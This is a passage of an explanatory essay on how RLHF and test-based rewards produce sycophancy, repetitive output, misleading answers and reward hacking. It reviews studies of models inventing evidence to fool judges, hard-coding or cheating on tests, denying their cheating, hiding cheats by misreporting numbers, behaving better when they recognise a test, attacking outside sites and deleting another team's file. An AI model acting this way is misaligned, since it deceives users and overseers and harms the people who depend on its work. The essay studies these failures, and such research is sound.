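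The overall preference for agreement was weak, and in many pairs both answers agreed with the user equally. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these findings weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them.

The Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims are an exception. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests that people who rate answers to their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena voters do, may share the mistakes in those prompts. But the three collections also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so comparing them does not show that this caused the exception.

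A weak preference can have a large effect after training. The more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that win rate to a reward lead of about 0.36 points, almost as large as the lead that could spread the opening compliment from 10% of answers to 46%.

If most claims in the data are true, the reward model can predict many choices with the simple rule that agreement is good, without learning when people want agreement. It can then apply the rule to false claims too. In that case, the raters would have rewarded agreement for good reasons, and the resulting sycophancy would be reward-model error after all. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this possibility but did not train a reward model on the data to test it. The more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways.

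### Sycophancy without human raters

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also showed that developers can introduce a preference for agreement through an AI judge. They had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, which they had picked because a judge asked to favour them was likely to favour sycophancy too. They did not mention agreement in the prompt for writing the rubrics, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

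For each rubric, they then trained one small Llama model against it and another against a rubric that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the desirable values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers on average, compared with 36.9% for the others. The difference was positive for all 20 values. For 20 values chosen at random, it was positive for some and negative for others, so the effect depends on what a rubric asks for.

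The judge may have applied these rubrics correctly. If the developers wanted a supportive model that still corrected mistakes, this is a specification error, because the rubrics did not describe what they wanted.

Sycophancy can also increase without a change in the reward. When the researchers put a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models, without any further training. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A company could therefore make its chatbot more sycophantic by adding a memory feature.

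### Preference for familiar text

Post-training often makes a model's answers less varied, a problem called mode collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of it to raters who prefer familiar text. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee, all three told the same one, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged.

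*Verbalized Sampling* represents this preference by splitting the reward into two parts:

r(y) = u(y) + α · log π₀(y)

Here u(y) is how useful the answer is, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, which serves as a measure of familiarity. A positive α means that raters prefer the more familiar of two equally useful answers. Substituting this reward into the exponential formula gives

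π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + αk) · e^(k·u(y))

If two jokes are equally good, they differ only in the first factor. Suppose the starting model tells the police joke twice as often as a fresher one. Without a preference for familiarity, training leaves the ratio at 2 to 1. The ratio becomes 4 to 1 with αk = 1 and 16 to 1 with αk = 3. The effect is largest for tasks with many equally good answers, such as writing jokes and stories.

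To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs whose answers were equally correct and measured how probable each answer was under two large base models, which had learned only to predict text. More probable answers tended to receive higher helpfulness ratings. The estimates of α were 0.57 ± 0.07 and 0.65 ± 0.07.

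These values cannot be used directly in the formula for a whole answer, because the researchers measured probability per token. Equally correct answers may also differ in usefulness. Familiar wording is often easier to understand, which would be a good reason to rate it as more helpful. The result therefore does not show that people were wrong to favour familiar text.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this preference could cause mode collapse even with a perfect reward model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collecting more comparisons would not remove it. The same paper shows that mode collapse is not inevitable, since some models produce text that is more varied than the text they are meant to match.

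Much of the variety also survives training, so models that favour the police joke can still tell other coffee jokes. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with their probabilities, instead of a single answer, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

A rater who picks the police joke over a riskier one may be choosing sensibly. People complain about the joke being repeated, as they do with compliments and goblins.

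### Overused words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether a similar preference explains why language models overuse certain words. They took about 9,850 medical abstracts from 2020, before many scientists wrote with AI. They then had two versions of a small Llama model, one from before post-training and one from after, continue the first half of each abstract.

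The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words before post-training and 51.4 times after. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier version, and used all but one of them more often than the human authors had in the real second halves. But post-training included several steps, so this comparison cannot show that human preferences caused the increase.

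Juzek and Ward therefore ran an experiment on 400 people from countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. They had the post-trained model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, and selected 30 pairs in which the two versions were similar in length but one contained many more of the overused words. They left out "delve" and other notorious words because people might have recognised them as typical of AI. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings.

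The participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their main test treated all ratings as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split, which is weak evidence that people prefer these words.

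Even if the preference is real, it is small compared with the change in the model. A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a lead of about 0.1 points. By a rough calculation with the exponential formula, a lead that small would make a word 80 times as frequent only if the pressure k were about 46. In the compliment example, k = 10 was enough to put compliments in 86% of answers.

"Nuanced" fits the explanation especially badly. Its use increased the most of any word, but when the version with more overused words contained "nuanced", participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that the word may have become conspicuous. Still, a reward that accurately recorded these participants' preferences would probably not have made "nuanced" more common. Training may have exaggerated the preferences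 of earlier raters, or another part of post-training may have introduced the word.

If human preferences did contribute, they may not have come from the people who complain about the results. Juzek and Ward note that raters are often young and live in the Global South, while most of the criticism of words such as "delve" has come from the Global North. If training favoured words that raters liked but users find annoying, recruiting raters who resemble the users would help. But Juzek and Ward also suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality, in which case a different group of raters in the same hurry might make the same choices.

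## Whether output that people prefer can be low in quality

If raters choose the padded egg answer and the reward model correctly predicts their choice, it is not obvious why the answer should count as bad. Chatbots exist to serve their users, and these users preferred the compliment and the five factors to "about ten minutes". A critic who disagrees may have different tastes. Professional judgement doesn't settle the question either, because the copy-editors who marked texts for slop agreed little on which texts were slop.

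A choice does not always show what the chooser wants. Some people who approve of an answer would change their minds if they judged it under different conditions.

| Kind of approval | Reader of the padded egg answer | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Knows that the padding delays the answer, and enjoys it | Nothing |
| Hurried | Skims the answer and takes its length for care | More time |
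| Misled | Believes a wrong cooking time because it sounds authoritative | Learning the right time |
| Sincere but later regretted | Enjoys the digressions while the pan boils dry | Living with the result |

A critic has little reason to object when a reader's approval is informed. A cook in a hurry would still find the answer poor, but this reader has a different standard, and the training produced an answer that meets it. The other three readers would reject the answer by their own standards, because they wanted care, a correct cooking time and a boiled egg and did not get them. A critic can therefore call the answer bad in their cases without appealing to anyone else's taste.

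A thumbs-up looks the same in all four cases, and more than one case can apply to the same thumbs-up. Telling the cases apart takes experiments that vary what people know, how long they have to judge the output, or when they judge it.

### Approval gained by misleading people

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can raise approval by misleading people, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a Llama 2 model was given a passage, a question and two possible answers, and had to argue for the answer it chose. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model wrote solutions to coding problems. A solution counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, and problems had 34 tests on average.

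For reading, the researchers tried a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their human judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

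Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the model gave an answer before or after training. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that judges approved |
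|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column gives the false positive rate for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reading reward and by 18.3 points in programming. With the task-specific reward, the readers ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

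Judges made some of these errors because they were rushed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read carefully. But the time limit was the same for answers from before and after training, so it cannot explain the increase by itself. The judges also put in no less effort after training. Programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

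The wrong answers themselves became more convincing after training. The reading model's answers contained invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterwards, the invented evidence was more plausible. For example, statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing persuaded one judge that a wrong answer was right. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test that a judge wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of a judge's tests. One of them passed every test its judge tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests. The later programs were also harder to read, so judges depended more on their tests.

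When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### A second look at the reading experiment

The flaws were larger than the published description suggested. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each passage to roughly its first 480 tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the shortened examples as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. Because the model usually lacked the information to work out the right answer and the reward model could not check it, training could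 improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward and the original code, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. The trained model also gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. They then showed the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

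To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and prompts but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose. They blame the missing text for all of the hacking in the original training, but this result counts against that explanation, because the decline disappeared even though the text was still missing. The result supports their wider point that the original finding is fragile. It doesn't show that the answers had stopped misleading people. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while correctness did not, and testing whether this still happened would require human judges.

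Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward. They made only limited checks of the programming task, and found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped solutions at 384 tokens. They suspect that this cap encouraged the dense programs that judges found hard to read.

Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real judges often cannot check everything either. That fairly describes much human rating, but the published paper did not mention it, and a developer would normally let a model read the text it is being asked about.

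The human results still show that training against a grader that cannot check the facts can produce answers that fool people, even people who have the passage in front of them. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary training, where the model can often find the right answer and the grader can often recognise it, so being correct may be the easiest way to score well. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They object that these experiments don't show how strong the effect is in standard RLHF.

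### Advice that takes the user's side

Personal advice can't be checked against a correct answer, so it is harder to show that someone was mistaken to approve of it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writers of all these posts to be at fault, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

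One writer had hung a bag of rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. According to The Decoder, the most popular human reply explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The table gives the differences, on seven-point scales, between people who received sycophantic replies and those who received non-sycophantic ones.

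| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more inclined to use the same adviser again.

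Participants were probably misled into some of this approval. They often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper that participants who talked to the other model described it this way about as often. Someone who asks for an outside opinion and gets their own back has not got what they asked for, even if they are pleased. Participants in the live conversations gave their ratings before learning in a debriefing that the researchers had fixed the model's stance in advance. Asking them again afterwards would have shown how much of the approval depended on not knowing this.

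Telling participants whether a reply came from a person or an AI did not have this effect. Participants who believed an AI had written a reply trusted it less and rated it lower, but sycophantic replies influenced them just as much. Knowing that an AI wrote the advice is evidently different from knowing that the AI is biased in one's favour.

In the live conversations, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the reverse. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the second version's severity, which may also explain why people preferred the first. Cheng and colleagues had considered using a neutral version, but people often took neutral replies as agreement. Nobody had established who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some participants may have been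 right to feel more confident.

The effects look weaker when sycophantic models are compared with a neutral model. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral model instructed to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic model did not blame the other party more than those who talked to the neutral model, and were no less willing to see the other side. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so both studies may be right.

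Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an assigned model talked to it every other day about topics such as relationships, careers and habits. By the end, users of the sycophantic model were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral model, although they spent as much time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. The apparent cause was that the sycophantic model made users feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did.

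A separate test gives the best evidence for taking people's choices at face value. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people talk to three unlabelled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic model, and they tended to say that it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging model were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

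Many of these people seem to have known what they were choosing. In another of the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic model higher than the neutral one for emotional support but about equal for practical information, so it is unfair to say they mistook sycophancy for better advice. If someone wants sympathy after a bad day, a sympathetic answer is a good one. But participants spent only a few minutes with each model, so they could judge the conversation but not the effects of three weeks of use.

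### Approval that people take back

Regret is hard to study because developers usually collect ratings during or soon after a conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found examples of regret in conversations with Claude. They used an automated classifier to look for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or take over personal decisions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's theory of persecution. In others, it declared a partner "toxic" or wrote a user's romantic messages word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

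The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind had a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had already acted on Claude's judgement against their own values. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted, then came back and wrote things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me".

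These figures compare different conversations, so they do not show that people approved of advice first and regretted it later. Regret was also one of the signs used to identify a harmful action, so the low ratings in that group partly result from how it was selected. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief received more positive ratings than average, and most of these users still held the belief. People cannot regret a mistake they have not noticed, so these users' lack of regret does not show that their approval was informed.

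Users' high ratings do not necessarily carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite such behaviour, then used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the best. The share of problematic answers among those selected changed little when the reward model had more answers to choose from. This reward model therefore did not favour the problematic answers that users apparently preferred, but it did not correct the behaviour either.

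Economists have long studied people who choose things they do not want on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest would rather the host took it away. Refilling the bowl would probably be right if it held salad.

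Their model applies this to an online feed. It divides a user into a reflective self, which weighs the value of continuing, and an impulsive self, which takes the next item whenever it is tempting. If the user visits at all, the expected results are

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, and W is the value of what the user could otherwise do with the time. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability q, and the impulsive self takes another regardless with probability p. The reflective self therefore enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then adds an average of p/(1 − p) items, each of which is worth nothing to the reflective self and takes up time worth W.

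The following figures use W = 1 and v = 1.4.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 items | 2.0 |
| Holds interest for longer | 6/7 | 0 | 7 items | 2.8 |
| More tempting | 4/5 | 2/3 | 7 items | 0 |

A company that looks only at session length cannot tell the two changes apart, although one makes the visit more valuable and the other makes it worthless. If p rises any further in the last row, the reflective self stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform varies only how tempting its content is, sessions are longest at exactly the point where the user gains nothing from them. The company would therefore see session length grow steadily until people suddenly quit.

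Temptation can help the user in the model. Suppose more tempting items are also more valuable, with v rising from 1.4 to 2.2 as p goes from 0 to 1. The user then benefits most at p = 0.5, where the visit is worth 3.0 instead of 2.0, and loses only if the company raises p further. A chatbot's warmth may work similarly. Some warmth could make a useful answer easier to take in, while a larger amount mainly keeps the conversation going.

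The model assumes that the company wants only to make users happy, so the result does not depend on a conflict between profit and users' interests. The company's mistake is to infer what people want from what they do. The model describes feeds, but a developer who trained a chatbot on conversation length would make the same inference.

### Pleasant once, tiresome in bulk

People got tired of OpenAI's goblins and the joke about the mugged coffee because both were repeated so often. This could happen even if nobody was hurried or misled when they chose an output, and people may not regret any particular choice.

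The problem comes from adding up separate judgements. Suppose that the first compliment of the week is worth 1 point to a user and each further one is worth 0.2 points less than the last, so the sixth is worth nothing and the seventh is annoying. Raters who each see only one compliment give it 1 point, so 20 compliments appear to be worth 20 points, but their actual total for the user is −18. The reward model could predict every rating perfectly and still overestimate the total value of the week's compliments to the user.

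*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which followed people over a month of conversations, provides some evidence for such a decline. Models that behaved as if they wanted a relationship were, on average, more engaging and likeable to these people than models that avoided one. The appeal faded as people got used to it, but their opinion of the models' usefulness didn't change. They liked moderately relationship-seeking models best and reacted badly to more intense ones, so a reward that rose with every increase in warmth would overshoot what they enjoyed.

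Some pleasing traits keep their appeal over time. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic model, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. A developer therefore cannot assume that users will tire of flattery and switch to something better. Ratings of whole weeks of use would show which traits become tiresome, but they are slow to collect, and a low rating is hard to trace to particular answers.

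### Who should judge

One reason to defer to users is that they know what they came for, and a developer usually doesn't. Someone who asks late at night how long to cook eggs may want company more than the answer. Experts also have their own habits and tastes, and they disagree with one another. Correcting output to improve its quality could therefore replace one group's taste with another's, as the complaints about "delve" suggest.

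The question is also partly about power, because a company that overrides its users' choices for their own good is being paternalistic, and a popular chatbot would impose the company's idea of good advice on millions of people at once. Some users were angry to lose GPT-4o, a model that critics considered too flattering, and it seems presumptuous to tell all of them that they did not really like it. Sharma and colleagues worry about dependence, but they warn that an AI also risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own values for theirs. They allow that the high ratings in their data may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and they do not regard deference as harmful in itself.

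The charge of paternalism is weak when users approve of an answer because they were misled. Readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment were paid to find the right answer, so training the model to be correct would have served the aim of a reader who accepted a wrong one. The charge is also weak when users approve in a hurry, provided that more time would have changed their verdict. Expert judgement is useful here as evidence of what users would conclude if they knew more. That evidence is strongest for facts and working code and weakest for tone, and experts have no special authority over what users should enjoy.

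A developer cannot avoid the decision by leaving everything to users, because the developer still has to choose which user feedback to train on. A rating after ten seconds, a rating after a week and a renewed subscription may all favour different answers.

The charge is stronger against regret. Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes, without setting out to prove, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. But the later judgement isn't always wiser. A person may enjoy an evening of idle conversation and feel guilty the next morning only because they think they ought to have been working. Regret also depends on luck. Someone who sends a love letter written by a chatbot may disown it if they are rejected but be delighted with the same letter if they are accepted. To count as evidence of low quality, regret should at least be common among people who used the same kind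 of answer, including those for whom things turned out well.

Harm to other people needs a separate argument, because paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. The objection of paternalism therefore does not apply when a flattering answer leads the user not to apologise to someone else. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the other person in the conflict did not rate the advice. Even if the user were fully informed and approved of the advice, that would not show it was good for both of them.

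Developers can also inform people's choices without restricting them. They could offer several styles, say which one tends to agree with the user, and ask users for their opinion again some weeks later. Offering a choice without that information would do less, since most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' test picked the sycophantic model. Cheng and colleagues suggested in 2025 that people's preferences might shift once they could see the sycophancy, but their experiments did not test this.

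Some users would presumably keep the flattering style with full knowledge and no regrets. A company may still decide not to offer it, perhaps because it wants its chatbot to be candid, but it could not justify this design decision by claiming to have corrected an error in its users' ratings.

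## When the reward is a test or an answer key

Training on tests and answer keys avoids arguments about users' tastes, because a program compares the model's output with a known result. This removes two of the gaps that complicated the egg answer, since there is no reward model to mispredict the raters and no rater to approve of a bad answer. A test can still fail to measure what its designers wanted, which is specification error. Raising the score is enough if the designers wanted only a high score, but if they wanted it to indicate something else, such as honest answers or working software, a model may raise it without providing either.

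### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test asks for a stranger's birthday, and the answer key gives one point for the right date and nothing for a wrong date or "I don't know". A random date will be right about once in 365 attempts, so guessing earns about 0.003 points on average. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so it scores higher than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero.

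Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods, and compare the models to students who bluff in exams. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer carries a penalty of c points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)c on average. Kalai and colleagues propose setting c = t/(1 − t), where t is how confident a model should be before it answers. The average is then positive exactly when p is greater than t.

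| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point (t = 50%) | 3 points (t = 75%) | 9 points (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

"I don't know" always scores zero, so answering helps a model only where the table shows a positive number. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its threshold. If the penalty is hidden, some tests will favour models that guess more and others will favour models that abstain more, and a model has no way to tell which kind of test it is taking.

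Most tests don't penalise wrong answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine used all-or-nothing scoring and gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that adding a few special tests for invented facts cannot outweigh the incentive to guess on the others. Guessing is harder to correct than overusing the opening "Certainly", because a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly all the other tests, while dropping the word has almost no effect on its scores.

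Unlike a training reward, a benchmark score influences a model only if developers train on similar answer keys or use the score to choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues argue from theory and did not train models under different answer keys to measure the effect.

Models also start guessing before they are trained for reward. According to their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model will probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after learning to predict text. Training for reward can then reinforce many of these guesses.

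An answer key selects more strongly for guesses that succeed more often. Suppose a model guesses half the time and admits ignorance half the time on a group of questions that it cannot tell apart, and the optimisation pressure k is 10. By the exponential formula, guesses with a 30% chance of success rise from 50% of its responses to 95%, but guesses with a one-in-365 chance rise only to 51%. An answer key should therefore mainly encourage bluffing where the model has some idea of the answer. Wilder guesses may be left over from earlier training, or the habit of guessing may have spread from questions where guesses succeed more often.

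Accuracy alone does not show how often a model guesses. Suppose two models take the same test and each fails to answer 40 questions correctly. The first gives two wrong answers and says "I don't know" 38 times, while the second gives 24 wrong answers and says it 16 times. If wrong answers carry no penalty, both models get the same score, although the second makes 12 times as many false statements. If each wrong answer lost a point, the second model would score 22 points lower than the first.

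It is debatable whether such guessing is reward hacking. The answer key contains no mistakes, and only correct answers earn points. If the company wants as many correct answers as possible, perhaps for users who can check them, the guessing is intended optimisation. If it wants answers that people can trust without checking, the key has a specification error, and a model that scores well by bluffing is exploiting it.

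### Code that passes its tests

Programmers check code with unit tests, small programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. Suppose a model has to write a function that calculates how long to boil an egg from its size and the desired firmness, and the tests check three combinations. A careful program works for every combination, a careless one handles those three but crashes when someone enters an unfamiliar size, and a hard-coded one just lists the three expected answers. If passing the tests is the only source of reward, all three programs earn the same reward.

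Training reinforces whichever kind of solution passes the tests most often. If a model solves a hard problem properly in 5% of its attempts and hard-codes the answers in 20%, then 80% of its passing attempts are hard-coded. If it solves an easy problem properly in 90% of its attempts and hard-codes the answers in 2%, only about 2% of its passing attempts are hard-coded. The same kind of test can therefore encourage proper solutions to easy problems and hard-coded answers to hard ones.

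METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that interfered with the scoring or looked for the expected answers instead of solving the task. METR added instructions to one task on which OpenAI's o3 often cheated, and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026) reports the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

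| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

None of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating. A difference of ten percentage points in the table is only two runs, which is too few to tell which instruction worked best.

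The task was not typical. Across one broad collection of software tasks, METR caught an earlier version of o3 cheating in only 0.7% of runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of research tasks where the model could see the whole scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to bypass and alerted the model to that option, though these tasks may also have been harder.

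METR also asked o3 whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said its actions were what the user wanted. Misunderstanding may therefore explain some of the cheating, but not all of it.

This is task gaming, because METR's scores had no effect on o3's training. METR infers that o3 had learned to cheat on similar tests in training and carried the habit over to METR's tests. That is plausible, but confirming it would require the training records.

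Whether an action is cheating can also depend on the purpose of the test. Rogero cites a study by the coding-tool company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix software problems in a benchmark. An auditing model judged that 63% of the successful fixes came from finding a known solution. Looking up an existing fix saves a programmer time at work, but it defeats the purpose of a benchmark meant to measure the ability to devise fixes.

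Cheating can make a test almost useless for measuring ability. METR (2026) found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

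The consequences can also reach beyond the test. Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked several targets, including Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks. The models were apparently trying to cheat on tests OpenAI had given them.

### Whether stronger models cheat more

Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. Of the studies Rogero lists, Cursor's found that they generally do, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same general trend, but its exception was Claude models. *SpecBench* found that more capable models cheated less.

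The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same tests, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. The rates were 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

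The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance, so they show no clear trend from one version to the next. The institute thinks that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not only on how capable the model is.

Differences in task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. A stronger model can solve more of a fixed set of tasks properly, so it has less to gain from cheating on them. But it is also better at finding flaws in a test, and people give it harder work. In another benchmark that Rogero cites, models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. A study with fixed tasks may therefore show an improvement that disappears when the tasks become harder along with the models.

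Some of the newest models rarely cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on tests by the safety firm Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly and includes crossing boundaries to reach a goal. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using.

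A low cheating rate may also mean that a model has recognised the test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. It cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one task, adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence reduced the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

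Fable 5.2 also made some of its cheating harder to detect by misreporting the numbers in its code. On first reading, peralice assumed the grader had wrongly flagged it for cheating. These results are tentative, since the work took only a couple of days.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR worried that if future models misbehaved much less, they might only have learned to avoid detection.

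### Overselling unfinished work

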